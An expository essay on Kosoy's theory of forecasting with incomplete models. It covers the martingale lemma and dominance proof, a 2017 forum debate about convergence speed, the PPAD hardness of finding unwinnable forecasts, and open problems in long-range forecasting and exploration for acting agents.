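Lemma B.1 of Kosoy's paper is a general statement about processes whose expected growth is proportional to the amount at stake. Let Xₙ be a gambler's total before bet n and Yₙ the amount at stake in that bet. The total can't change by more than Yₙ in that round, and prudence guarantees that it grows by at least αYₙ on average. The lemma draws two conclusions, each with probability 1:

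a. The total never falls without limit.

b. If the total stays below some limit, the sum of all the stakes Y₀ + Y₁ + Y₂ + … is finite.

The proof first removes the guaranteed part of the profit by looking at

Zₙ = Xₙ − α(Y₀ + … + Yₙ₋₁).

On average Z never falls from one round to the next, which makes it what probability theorists call a submartingale. The proof then groups the rounds into blocks, each of which lasts until its stakes add up to at least 1. In a single block Z can change by only a limited amount, which Kosoy takes to be 3 after rescaling. (Subtracting the guaranteed profit can push this slightly above 3, which changes the constant 18 below but not the argument.)

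The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits how far a process like this is likely to fall. After k blocks, the probability that Z is more than k^(3/4) below its starting value is at most exp(−√k/18). These probabilities have a finite sum over all k, so with probability 1 only finitely many such falls happen. From some block on, then, the gambler's total at the end of block k is at least

X₀ + αk − k^(3/4).

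The table applies this to a gambler who buys one share in every round at a price of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.7. Each round is then its own block, and α can be 0.2.

| Blocks k | Guaranteed part αk | Allowance for luck k^(3/4) | Bound on the probability of a larger fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 32 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 31,623 | below 10⁻²⁴ |

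Any exponent between ½ and 1 would work in place of ¾. It has to be greater than ½ for the probabilities to have a finite sum, and less than 1 for the guaranteed profit to outgrow the allowance.

If the stakes add up to infinity, there are infinitely many blocks, so the total grows without limit and its losses are bounded. If the stakes have a finite sum, the total can't move further than that sum in either direction, so its losses are bounded too. This proves conclusion a, and also b, because the total can stay below a limit only if the stakes have a finite sum.

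The lemma applies to quantities that are known at each step, but a gambler's total isn't known while some bets are open. Kosoy therefore replaces the total with its expected value given the observations so far. The rule Γ keeps the difference between the total and this expected value bounded, so the lemma's conclusions also hold for the total.

### From limited winnings to accurate forecasts

Theorem B.1 combines this lemma with dominance. Let S be a prudent strategy for the true environment μ, and let the forecaster dominate ΓS. Then, with probability 1, the expected profits of the bets S would make against the forecaster have a finite sum over all steps, so they tend to zero.

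Conclusion a of the lemma implies that the possible losses of ΓS stay bounded with probability 1. Dominance then bounds its winnings, and conclusion b implies that the sum of its stakes is finite.

This covers only the rounds in which ΓS bets, and the forecasts could still be bad in the others. But because the stakes have a finite sum, ΓS skips only finitely many bets. From some step on, all later stakes add up to less than ½, and the uncertainty left in the earlier bets also falls below ½ as the observations come in. The largest and smallest possible totals then differ by less than 1, so ΓS makes every bet that S prescribes. The expected profit of a bet is never larger than the amount at stake, so the expected profits also have a finite sum.

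Let M be a true model and S a strategy that always makes savvy bets with tolerance ε. If the forecast at step n is at distance rₙ from the conditional set, the expected profit is at least ½(rₙ − ε)rₙ. The expected profit can tend to zero only if any excess of rₙ over ε also tends to zero. In the example with ε = 0.05, every round with a price of 0.5 or less adds at least 0.0056 to the sum of expected profits, so if the sum is 1, there can be at most 180 such rounds. A round with a price of 0.62, just below the point at which the gambler stops, adds only about 0.00009, but there can still be only finitely many such rounds.

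The Bayesian mixture that never learned the copying rule fails this test. On the sequence of zeros, it always assigns probability ⅔ to a copy, so its forecast stays at least ⅔ × ⅓ = 0.222 from the copying model's. A gambler with a tolerance of 0.05 that bets only on the next bit would buy about 0.086 shares in a successful copy at a price of ⅔ and gain 0.029 on every pair. After a million pairs, it would have gained almost 29,000 without ever risking more than 0.06. The mixture doesn't dominate this gambler, so Theorem B.1 doesn't apply to the mixture.

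Theorem B.1 has a counterpart in logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no efficient method can repeatedly make investments that are guaranteed to earn a fixed fraction of the amount invested, unless the amounts shrink to zero. In their setting, the profit on each investment eventually becomes certain in every world consistent with the axioms. A gambler for an incomplete model expects a profit but isn't guaranteed one, and can be unlucky for a long time, so Kosoy's proof needs Lemma B.1.

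### One gambler for each tolerance

The proof uses infinitely many gamblers for each model M, with tolerances ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because with a single gambler of tolerance zero, the fraction α = ε/4 would also be zero. The models are countable, so the pairs of a model and a tolerance are too. Two forecasts are never more than 2 apart, so the bets are bounded, as the definition of a gambling strategy requires. By Theorem A.1, one forecaster dominates all of these gamblers.

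For a true model M and each positive whole number k, the distance between the forecast and the conditional set then exceeds 1/k by at most an amount that tends to zero. This holds with probability 1 for each k, and therefore for all k at once, because countably many events of probability zero together have probability zero. The distance therefore tends to zero with probability 1, as Theorem 1 states.

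For the model "the next bit is 1 with probability at least 0.7", the gambler with tolerance 1/k buys only at prices below 0.7 − 1.5/k.

| k | Tolerance | The gambler buys at prices below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 or 0.5 | never buys |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.685 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.6985 |

Because the market's combined total is never positive, gamblers for true models can profit only at the expense of gamblers for false ones. If every model on the list is true, no gambler ever bets. Any bet would have a positive expected profit under the true environment, and so would the weighted sum of all the bets, but the forecaster always chooses a forecast at which that sum can't win on any sequence. The forecast must therefore be within each gambler's tolerance from the step at which that gambler joins the market.

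If the forecaster's list contained only the two rules "the second bit copies the first" and "the first bit is 0", it would thus respect both without any evidence. It needs evidence only to tell true models from false ones, by letting the gamblers who bet on the false ones use up their budgets.

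## How fast the forecaster learns and what it costs to compute

Theorem 1 guarantees that the forecasts converge to every true model on the list, but it gives no bound on how long this takes and no procedure for computing the forecasts. Readers asked about the speed of convergence in 2017, in a forum discussion about logical induction that Kosoy joined.

### A guarantee without a deadline

The main critic was a commenter named Rob, who thought the central objection in his essay on logical induction also applied to Kosoy's paper. Dominance concerns only whether a gambler can win without limit, not how long the forecaster takes to correct the error that the gambler exploits.

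The objection is stronger when there are many gamblers. Suppose each gambler stands for one property that the forecasts should have, such as being within 0.01 of the copying model. Dominance implies that each property holds from some step onwards, but that step can differ between properties, and there may be no step at which they all hold. This is called pointwise convergence, as opposed to uniform convergence, in which all the properties hold from the same step onwards.

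In the formula for the combined bet, gambler k joins at step k. After a thousand observations, 1,001 gamblers have joined and infinitely many have not. The forecasts then don't depend on the absent gamblers, so dominance can't imply anything about how well the forecasts do by the absent gamblers' standards.

Rob also asked what would happen if the logical induction algorithm stopped adding traders after some unimaginably large number. The theorems would no longer follow, but nobody would ever see a difference in the output. So whatever makes the algorithm's early probabilities good or bad must be something other than the property that the theorems rest on. Rob compared this to finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method, which follows the function's slope, and a much cruder method that tries the rational numbers one by one in an arbitrary order both get as close to the answer as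 one likes, but only Newton's method is useful.

Kosoy accepted that the convergence isn't uniform and replied that it can't be. If two models first differ at a very late step, no learner can tell them apart before then. For example, one complete model holds that every bit is 0, and another holds that the first 1 comes at bit one million. A Bayesian mixture that starts with equal weights on both still has equal weights after 999,999 zeros, so it gives probability 1/2 to the next bit being 0. The list can include a model for every possible position of the first 1, so no single step is late enough to distinguish all of them from the all-zeros model.

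Another participant made a similar point about logical induction. A trader's program can contain a list of true statements that are hard to prove. If the market prices one of them at one cent, the trader multiplies its money by a hundred, and the market will always underprice some true statement.

Kosoy also replied that the paper adds gamblers one at a time only so that the dominance theorem can cover gamblers whose bets grow without limit. The gamblers that represent incomplete models make bounded bets, so all of them could join at the first step. Kosoy added that Blackwell and Dubins's influential paper on merging didn't give a rate either. On the comparison with Newton's method, Kosoy answered that it was not obvious that any forecaster could dominate countably many gamblers, whereas it is obvious that some method can approach a zero of a function.

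Letting every gambler join at once only partly answers the objection, because the order of the list still matters. With the weights in Kosoy's paper, the thousandth gambler has a millionth of the first one's weight, so it has almost no effect on the early prices. The theorem holds for any order, including one that starts with a billion useless gamblers.

The two also disagreed about what the order means. Rob contrasted it with the order in structural risk minimization, a statistical method for choosing among increasingly rich classes of hypotheses, such as polynomials of degree one, two, three and so on. That order follows a measure of how many patterns each class can fit, and this measure appears in the formula for the expected error. Rob argued that the list of traders in logical induction has no such justification. Kosoy answered that the order of the polynomials is also prior information,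 and that it works because most functions people want to fit are fairly smooth. Gamblers could likewise be ordered by the length of the shortest program that describes them, as in Solomonoff induction, on the expectation that simple patterns matter more.

Logical induction also faces an obstacle from logic itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above, say, 99 cents. With such a function for each threshold, a program could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the program eventually sees a price below some threshold after the day given for that threshold. No program can decide provability for a theory that can describe computation,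 so the functions can't be computable.

### A limit on winnings

Kosoy then gave a stronger statement that follows from the proof of dominance. Let ξ(j) be the weight of gambler j and ζ(c) the weight of its copy with budget c. Suppose that, up to some step, gambler k's possible losses have stayed below b. Then up to that step its possible winnings have been at most

Σ ξ(j) ζ(c) c / ( ξ(k) Σ_{c>b} ζ(c) ),

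where the upper sum runs over all gamblers j and budgets c. The upper sum is the most that all the copies in the market can lose together, and the lower part is the combined weight of gambler k's copies with budgets above b. Unlike the definition of dominance, this statement holds at every finite step.

The bound is easy to calculate if the weights halve each time. For k = 0, 1, 2, … let ξ(k) = 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, and for c = 1, 2, 3, … let ζ(c) = 2⁻ᶜ. The sum in the numerator is then 2 and the denominator is 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ × 2⁻ᵇ, so the bound is 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁺². The first gambler (k = 0) can win at most 8 if its possible losses stay below 1 (b = 1), and the tenth (k = 9) can win at most 4,096 under the same condition.

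The weights in Kosoy's paper, 1/(k + 1)² for the gambler and 1/c³ for the budget, are smaller at the start of the list and much larger for the rest.

| Gambler's place on the list | Possible losses stay below | Bound with halving weights | Bound with the paper's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 8 | 13.4 |
| tenth | 1 | 4,096 | 1,339 |
| hundredth | 1 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 134,000 |
| first | 100 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 54,700 |

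If a gambler's weight is 2 to the minus its program length, each extra bit in the program doubles the gambler's bound. In Solomonoff induction, switching to another programming language changes every weight by at most a constant factor, so the choice of language has a limited effect. Kosoy did not know whether markets built on different languages would make similar forecasts, particularly when the programs have to run within a time limit.

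### From winnings to the number of bad forecasts

A limit on a gambler's winnings also limits how often the forecaster can make a given mistake. Suppose a gambler betting on the copying rule waits for the first bit of each pair. It then buys one share in a successful copy at any price up to 0.5, less than one share at higher prices, and nothing at 0.6 or above. If the rule is true, the gambler gains at least 0.5 whenever the price is 0.5 or lower, and its possible losses never reach 1. If it is first on the list, its winnings are bounded by 8, so at most 16 pairs can have such a price, and the limit rises to 8,192 pairs if it is tenth.

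These pairs can come at any time. Another gambler on the list might bet that the copying stops at pair one million. It places no bets before then, so it still has its whole budget when it starts to push the price down. Kosoy described the result as something like a bound on the number of mistakes, a standard kind of guarantee in online learning, and not a bound on how long convergence takes.

The limit of 8,192 is much looser than the one for a Bayesian mixture. If a mixture gives the true model a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and that model is deterministic, the mixture's total loss is at most ten bits, so it can give the next observation a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times.

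Most of this gap comes from the gambler's fixed stake. Suppose the tenth gambler starts with 1 and reinvests its winnings, buying two shares for each unit of money it has whenever the price of a copy is 0.5 or lower. It can never lose more than its initial 1, and each purchase at least doubles its money if the rule is true, so after n purchases its winnings are at least 2ⁿ − 1. The bound on winnings for a gambler whose possible losses stay below 2 is 2¹³, or 8,192, so there can be at most 13 purchases at these prices. The dominance theorem covers this gambler. Kosoy's convergence proof uses only strategies with bounded bets, but the list can include others.

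When the true model involves chance, even a good gambler can have a losing streak, so the bound holds only with some probability. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 0.7, and a gambler buys one share in 1 every round at a price of 0.5. The probability that its possible losses ever reach 3 is (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4%. If they never do, and the gambler is first on the list, it can win at most 32. It gains 0.2 a round on average, so if the price stayed at 0.5, its winnings would pass that limit after about 160 rounds. If the gambler is tenth on the list, the limit is 16,384, and passing it would take about 82,000 rounds.

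Kosoy conjectured a more general result for forecasts of the next bit. A true incomplete model gives an interval of allowed probabilities, and the total distance by which the forecasts miss that interval should have a bound that depends on the model's weight. Kosoy didn't prove this for the market. Kusum proved a bound of this kind in 2026, but for a different predictor.

### Why the price is hard to find

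Forecasting a yes-or-no event takes little compute, because binary search finds a price at which the combined bet can't win. Perdomo and Recht use this idea to derive near-optimal methods for several standard forecasting problems, including learning from expert advice and estimating quantiles. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) uses it to combine many weak prediction rules. Its algorithm needs only one learner for the weak rules, while the earlier methods the paper compares it with maintain large collections of learners. The algorithm also has explicit rates against an adversary that reacts to past forecasts.

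Computing the forecast becomes difficult when there are many outcomes. Kosoy's Lemma A.1 proves that an unwinnable forecast exists but doesn't give a way to find it. The market maker in logical induction searches for prices by trying price lists one after another, but with twenty sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible lists. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time of their algorithm as underspecified, because it depends on how the rational numbers and the traders are ordered.

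There is a reason to doubt that any general method can be fast. Take a finite set of outcomes and any continuous map T that turns a forecast ν into another forecast T(ν). Let a gambler buy T(ν)ₓ − νₓ shares in each outcome x, and sell where this number is negative. If we average the payoff over the outcomes with the probabilities in T(ν), we get

Σₓ (T(ν)ₓ − νₓ)².

If the gambler can't win more than ε on any outcome, this average can't exceed ε either, so T moves ν by a distance of at most √ε. So a forecast the gambler can't beat is a fixed point of T, and one it can barely beat is nearly a fixed point. A fast method for finding forecasts that such gamblers can't beat would therefore also be a fast method for finding fixed points of every such map.

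Computer scientists believe that this is impossible. Finding approximate fixed points belongs to a class of problems called PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs". Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class to study search problems whose solutions are known to exist because of fixed-point arguments. In its basic problem, a short program describes an enormous network of one-way links, with at most one link into each node and one link out. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist because the path has to end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would give fast methods for the whole class. One such problem is computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies where neither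 player gains by changing only their own.

*(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) connects PPAD to forecasts that must be right on average, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of about 30%. The forecaster predicts the moves of two players in a game, and in every round each player responds almost optimally to the forecast of the other's move. If the forecasts match the frequencies of the moves, a forecast from a random round is probably close to the players' own responses to it, and those responses form an approximate equilibrium. A forecaster that matched the frequencies in total computing time polynomial in the number of outcomes and the required precision would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

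Their tests vary continuously with the forecast, so Kosoy's gamblers could bet on them. The result doesn't apply to dominance itself, which has no rate, but a market that reduced these errors at a polynomial rate would face the same barrier. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) distinguishes forecasting procedures that need a fixed point at every step from those that only need to solve a minimax problem, which takes polynomial time. Continuous deterministic calibration needs fixed points.

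The same hardness appears when predictions influence what they predict. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a stable point is PPAD-hard. A stable point is a prediction rule that is still the best for the data its use produces.

Accepting approximate answers doesn't generally make the computation easier. Researchers study this question with generalized circuits, which are networks of simple arithmetic gates that can feed back into themselves. The task is to find values consistent with all the gates. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) proves that this is PPAD-complete for any constant error below 1/6 at each gate and can be done in polynomial time for errors of 1/6 or more. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, as stated in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), is that the problem stays hard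 for some small constant error even if a small fixed fraction of the gates can fail completely. The problem becomes easy if more than a fifth of the gates may fail. The same paper assumes the conjecture for one of its main theorems. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint on the conjecture, *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: A quasilinear reduction*, dated 25 September 2026.

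Kosoy's construction uses exact fixed points, which may be even harder to find. They can involve irrational numbers, and complexity theorists put the problem of finding them in a separate class, FIXP. According to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026), computing an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is complete for this class.

### Prices as the minimum of a convex function

These results are for arbitrary continuous bets, but the gamblers for incomplete models are more restricted. In an informal note, Kosoy wrote that computing a dominant forecaster seems much harder than Bayesian inference, which takes little compute when there are a moderate number of models and each is easy to compute. Kosoy then proposed a large class of gamblers for which the fixed point should be easy to find.

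Suppose the combined bet is minus the gradient of a convex function g of the forecast. The gambler's payoff on an outcome is then the rate at which g falls as the forecast moves straight towards certainty of that outcome. At the minimum of g, no move can make g fall, so no outcome gives a positive payoff. The unwinnable forecast is therefore the minimum of g, and there are well-known fast methods for finding the minimum of a convex function.

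The two gamblers who settled on a price of 0.55 show how this works. The gambler who buys 0.7 − p shares in 1 below a price of 0.7 corresponds to the function ½(0.7 − p)₊², where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The one who buys p − 0.4 shares in 0 above a price of 0.4 corresponds to ½(p − 0.4)₊². Between 0.4 and 0.7, the slope of the sum is

−(0.7 − p) + (p − 0.4) = 2p − 1.1,

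which is zero at p = 0.55. Reducing the second gambler's stake to a tenth multiplies its function by 0.1 and moves the minimum to about 0.673, the same price as before. A weighted sum of convex functions is convex, so any number of these gamblers can be combined.

The earlier example with three outcomes fits too. Its gambler bought 0.9 − ν₀ shares in 0 and 0.5 − ν₁ shares in 1, and sold ν₂ shares in 2. This trade is minus the gradient of half the squared distance from the forecast to the point (0.9, 0.5, 0). The entries of that point add up to 1.4, so it isn't a forecast. The closest forecast to it is (0.7, 0.3, 0), which was the fixed point.

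Many continuous bets don't have this form. Suppose a gambler buys ν₀ shares in outcome 1, ν₁ shares in outcome 2 and ν₂ shares in outcome 0. Raising the probability of 0 increases the gambler's demand for 1, but raising the probability of 1 doesn't affect the demand for 0. If the bet were a gradient, these two effects would be equal.

For an incomplete model M, the natural choice is g = ½(r − ε)² when the distance r between the forecast and M is greater than the tolerance ε, and g = 0 otherwise. Where the distance has a gradient, the resulting bet is savvy. Its size is at most r − ε, and its expected profit under every member of M is at least (r − ε)r, twice what the definition requires. For the model "the next bit is 1 with probability at least 0.7", with a price of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, the bet buys 0.0556 shares, the most that the savvy conditions allow.

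The note's argument that the minimum is unwinnable relies on a reversed inequality, under which the payoff on an outcome is at most the drop in g from the forecast to certainty of that outcome. For a convex function, the payoff is at least that drop. For example, at a price of 0.5, the 0.7 gambler gains 0.1 if the bit is 1, while its g falls by only 0.02. The argument from slopes avoids the problem. The corrected inequality also helps to explain why these gamblers profit, since g is zero on the model and positive away from it.

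### What the convex proposal leaves open

Kosoy noted the idea for later work and wrote only that the class "probably" includes gamblers for incomplete models. The first obstacle is that the distance from a model is not differentiable everywhere. Suppose there are three outcomes, all at distance 1 from each other, and the model contains only the forecast that gives each a probability of 1/3. The forecasts (0.6, 0.33, 0.07) and (0.6, 0.34, 0.06) are both about 0.18 from the model. With a tolerance of 0.03, the gambler buys about 0.05 shares in the middle outcome at the first forecast and sells about 0.05 at the second, because the bet is discontinuous where the middle probability passes 1/3. Kosoy suggested smoothing the distance slightly, or letting the gambler offer a range of purchases at such points and using a fixed-point theorem that allows for this.

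Budgets are another obstacle, which the note doesn't discuss. The factor that shrinks a bet to fit its budget depends on the current forecast, and a gradient multiplied by such a factor is generally no longer a gradient. For gamblers with bounded bets, a cruder rule would fix this, in which a copy stops betting as soon as its remaining budget is smaller than the most its next bet could lose at any forecast. This decision depends only on the past, so the bet remains a gradient until the copy stops. Copies with somewhat larger budgets still follow the original gambler exactly, which is enough for the dominance proof.

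A weaker condition than convexity may be enough. The fixed-point condition is a variational inequality, and *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) gives a fast method for those that satisfy the Minty condition. In betting terms, this condition requires that there be fixed probabilities for the outcomes under which the combined bet never has a negative expected profit, whatever the forecast. If the models on the list have a member in common, their gamblers satisfy the condition automatically, even after their bets are shrunk. But no learning is needed in that case, because every gambler accepts the shared member as the forecast. When the models contradict each other, the condition can fail.

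### Forecasts drawn at random

Another approach, from *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025), is to look for a probability distribution over points that satisfies the inequality on average, instead of a single point that satisfies it exactly. In the market, this means the forecaster draws its forecast at random, and the gamblers' expected winnings can be at most slightly above zero, whatever the outcome. Such a distribution exists even if the bets are discontinuous, and computing it takes time polynomial in the number of outcomes and digits of precision. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) applies the same relaxation to fixed points. For example, a map that sends every number below 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0 has no fixed point, but if one picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the map leaves the average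 unchanged.

The problem gets harder the more the outcome can depend on the forecast. In the basic version, as in Vovk's randomized forecasting, the outcome can't depend on which forecast is drawn at random. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues also covers outcomes whose probabilities are any linear function of the drawn forecast, such as a bit that is 1 with probability 1 − p when the forecast is p. They show that the problem is already PPAD-hard if the dependence can be quadratic, and with no restriction it is generally as hard as the original problem. Kosoy's theorem allows any dependence, so a forecaster that randomizes would need a weaker version of the theorem.

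All these fast methods take time polynomial in the number of outcomes, and in Kosoy's setting an outcome is a whole sequence of observations. With the halving metric, the forecaster can ignore everything beyond the next ten bits with an error of about 0.001 in distance, so it only has to consider 1,024 sequences. If the metric instead puts full weight on errors up to a hundred steps ahead, the forecaster has to consider 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, which is too many to list.

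## What the guarantee leaves out

Theorem 1 covers only forecasts over a horizon fixed in advance, and only the features of the stream that a true model on the list describes. It also concerns only prediction, whereas Kosoy wanted forecasts for an agent that has to act. These limits would remain even with unlimited time and computing power.

### Long-range forecasts

Suppose the copying rule is true, and the forecaster gives every future pair an independent 0.001 chance of breaking it. This forecast is very close to the model in the halving metric. Changing the second bit of each broken pair to match the first turns the forecast into a member of the model, and at the start of a pair this moves a sequence by less than 0.0007 on average. But the forecast gives 10,000 unbroken pairs a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. It gives probability 0 to the event that no copy ever fails, and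 every member of the model gives that event probability 1. The total variation distance between the forecast and the model is therefore 1, the largest possible.

Theorem 1 eventually excludes this forecast, because its distance from the model stays the same. But a forecaster can meet the theorem's requirement by lowering its predicted failure rate, for example to 1/n after n unbroken pairs. Its distance from the model in the rescaled metric then tends to zero, although the total variation distance remains 1. The table compares this forecaster, and one that uses the rate 1/n², with a Bayesian who starts with equal weights on "copies never fail" and "copies fail at a rate of 0.001". All three have seen 10,000 unbroken pairs.

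| Forecaster | Next 10,000 pairs hold | Next 100 million pairs hold | Rule never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate 1/n | 37% | almost 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate 1/n² | 99.99% | 37% | 0 |
| Bayesian | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.995% |

Metrics with a longer horizon would rule out the failure rate 1/n, but for any horizon fixed in advance, some smaller failure rate still passes. The Bayesian can become confident about the whole future because it gives positive weight to a permanent rule, which is one of its two hypotheses.

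*Realizable and Nonrealizable Prediction Problems* describes convergence in total variation as a very strong requirement. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* reports that good convergence rates are known for Bayesian mixtures under weaker distances, which cover a limited number of steps ahead.

Kosoy asked in 2017 whether Theorem 1 would still hold with total variation in place of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance. The May 2017 paper doesn't answer the question, and Kusum's 2026 extension to longer forecasts concerns finite horizons. The market proof doesn't carry over directly, because "no copy ever fails" isn't a continuous function of the sequence, so no gambler can buy a share in it.

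For some short lists, a forecaster designed by hand does converge in total variation. Suppose the list contains only the copying rule and the model in which each copy fails with probability 0.001, whatever happened before. After n pairs, the forecaster looks at the most recent half of them. If it finds no failure there, it predicts that copies will never fail again. Otherwise it predicts failures at the rate of 0.001. Under the copying rule, it is always right. Under the other model, a recent half without failures becomes so unlikely as n grows that, with probability 1, the forecaster is misled only finitely often. So from some step on, it predicts exactly as the true model does. The open question is whether some forecaster can do this for every countable list, including lists with models too similar for any test to separate.

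### Features that no true model describes

Suppose the copying rule is the only model on the list and every bit is 0. The forecaster learns that the second bit of each pair copies the first, but it may keep giving the first bit a 99% chance of being 1. Its log loss is then 6.6 bits per pair, compared with one bit for a forecaster that treats the first bit as a fair coin. Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee that adding the fair coin to the list as a complete model would help, because a stream of zeros doesn't come from a fair coin.

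The theorem doesn't apply if every model on the list is false. Suppose again that the copying rule is the only model, but every tenth pair breaks it, and that the conditional sets require only future copies to succeed. A forecaster that is certain of every copy then satisfies the model at each step, even after earlier copies have failed. The gamblers for the copying rule have nothing to correct, so they never bet and never lose money. The forecaster can therefore remain certain of copying through any number of failures and still dominate every gambler on its list.

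Dominance does hold on every sequence, though, so it can give useful guarantees here if the list includes suitable gamblers. Take any rule that gives the next bit a probability q of being 1. The rule may use the whole history, and it may stay silent in some rounds. Let p be the forecaster's probability and let y be the bit. A gambler starts with wealth W = 1 and buys ½W(q − p) shares in 1 whenever the rule makes a prediction. Each such round multiplies its wealth by

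1 + ½(q − p)(y − p),

which is never less than ½. The gambler can't lose more than its initial 1, so a dominant forecaster must limit its winnings on every sequence. Since ln(1 + u) ≥ u − u² for u between −½ and ½, a little algebra gives

ln W ≥ ¼ × [sum of (y − p)² − sum of (y − q)²],

where both sums run over the rounds in which the rule makes a prediction. The bracket is the forecaster's total squared error minus the rule's. With the halving weights, the first gambler on the list can win at most 8, so W never exceeds 9 and the forecaster's total squared error never exceeds the rule's by more than 4 ln 9, or about 8.8. For the tenth gambler, the limit is about 33.

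In the example with a failure in every tenth pair, a rule that gives each copy a 90% chance averages a squared error of 0.09 per pair, while the forecaster that is certain of copying averages 0.1. The difference adds up to 8.8 after about 880 pairs, so if this rule's gambler is first on the list, the forecaster can't stay certain for much longer than that.

This is the familiar guarantee for the unrealizable setting, with its familiar weaknesses.

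### Several true models at once

When several models are true, Kosoy's theorem guarantees that the forecasts converge to each of them separately, but not that they converge to what the models imply together.

For example, let each observation be 0, 1 or 2. Under model A, 1 and 2 are equally likely at every step. Under model B, 1 is more likely than 2 at step n by a factor of 1 + 1/n. Both models can be true only if 1 and 2 have probability zero, so the observation must always be 0. A forecaster that always gives 1 and 2 a probability of ½ each satisfies model A exactly. At step n, its probabilities are only about 1/(4n) away from satisfying model B, and this gap tends to zero. The forecaster therefore converges to both models, as Theorem 1 requires, but it always gives probability zero to 0, the only value that occurs.

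The remedy is to add the intersection of A and B to the list as a separate model. Its conditional sets can be the overlaps of those of A and B, which meet all three conditions for a regular upper bound. In the example, the overlap contains a single forecast, zeros forever, and the forecaster must converge to it. The extra model isn't needed when both models are rules that hold with certainty, like the two rules for the all-zeros sequence.

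Adding every finite intersection keeps the list countable, but ten models have 1,023 of them, counting the models themselves, and a hundred models have more than 10³⁰. Most would have tiny weights and so would take a long time to influence the forecasts. The list can't include every infinite intersection, because there may be uncountably many.

Forecasts made at different times may also be inconsistent, since they need not be conditionals of one prior. Suppose the forecaster gives rain on Friday a 30% chance every Monday and a 40% chance every Tuesday, whatever happened in between. A gambler could buy a share in rain each Monday and sell it on Tuesday, gaining 0.1 a week without risk. A forecaster that dominates this gambler can't continue the pattern forever. However, the gamblers that Kosoy constructs for incomplete models bet only against forecasts that violate a model, so Theorem 1 by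 itself doesn't prevent such drift. An agent that relied on these forecasts might make a plan on Monday and drop it on Tuesday without having learned anything relevant.

### From forecasting to acting

In 2017 Kosoy proposed an agent that maximizes expected utility under the market's forecasts, hoping to extend an advantage of Bayesian agents to incomplete models. A Bayesian agent whose prior covers the true environment learns to forecast the results of its own behavior at a speed that doesn't depend on its goals. If it cares enough about the distant future, it will have time to learn and then make good long-term plans.

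Kosoy considered two versions of the market. In one, the market would price some events that are never observed, like the undecidable sentences in logical induction. In the other, the agent would have to condition the forecast on its own policy, as in evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. Kosoy suspected the two were equivalent.

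Both versions have a problem with exploration. Suppose an agent can pull lever A, which gives a reward of 0.5, or lever B, which always gives 1. The list contains the true model "whenever the agent pulls B, it receives 1". The forecast assigns a probability of 0.001 to the agent pulling B next, and predicts a reward of 0 if it does. The forecast therefore assigns only 0.001 probability to outcomes that violate the model, so it is close to the model even though it is entirely wrong about B. An agent that acts on this forecast always pulls A. The forecast's probability of pulling B can then fall to zero, which brings it closer to the model without correcting the mistake about B. Theorem 1 still holds, but the agent receives only half of the available reward forever.

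Kosoy knew that forecasts of untried actions would require exploration. Finding the best policy might require exploring for as long as the agent plans ahead, which would defeat the purpose of long-term planning. Kosoy hoped that more cautious exploration could still give a weaker guarantee, especially if the agent could consult a human expert.

A commenter on the forum thought the obvious solution was to let the market's participants recommend exploratory actions. But the result might perform no better than a collection of agents that act in the environment and gain influence when they do well. Policy gradient methods work in much the same way, improving behavior by trial and error without modeling the environment. The commenter wanted to know what the models would add, and thought this would be hard to say without a clear theory of exploration.

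Kosoy replied with a research program in three steps. The first is to identify classes of environments, or of incomplete models, in which some policy has sublinear regret, meaning that its average shortfall per step tends to zero. The second is to prove that an agent with a prior or a market built from such a class also has sublinear regret if it discounts the future slowly enough. The third is to try to show that several such agents can satisfy enough of each other's incomplete models to settle into stable play.

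The commenter also asked whether the agents would reach a Nash equilibrium. Kosoy suggested a model of the form "if you follow this policy, your reward will be at least this much". Ignoring exploration, an agent that learned the model would eventually do at least as well as the policy, provided the lower bound was tight. In a game, this ensures only that each player does as well as some set of simple strategies, which is less than an equilibrium requires.

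### Judging actions by their worst case

Later work by Kosoy on learning to act uses the whole set of probabilities instead of a single forecast. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and observes an outcome that determines its reward. A hypothesis assigns each arm a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. Each time the agent picks an arm, the outcome may be drawn from any distribution in that arm's set, and which distribution is used can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent rates an arm by its lowest expected reward over the set.

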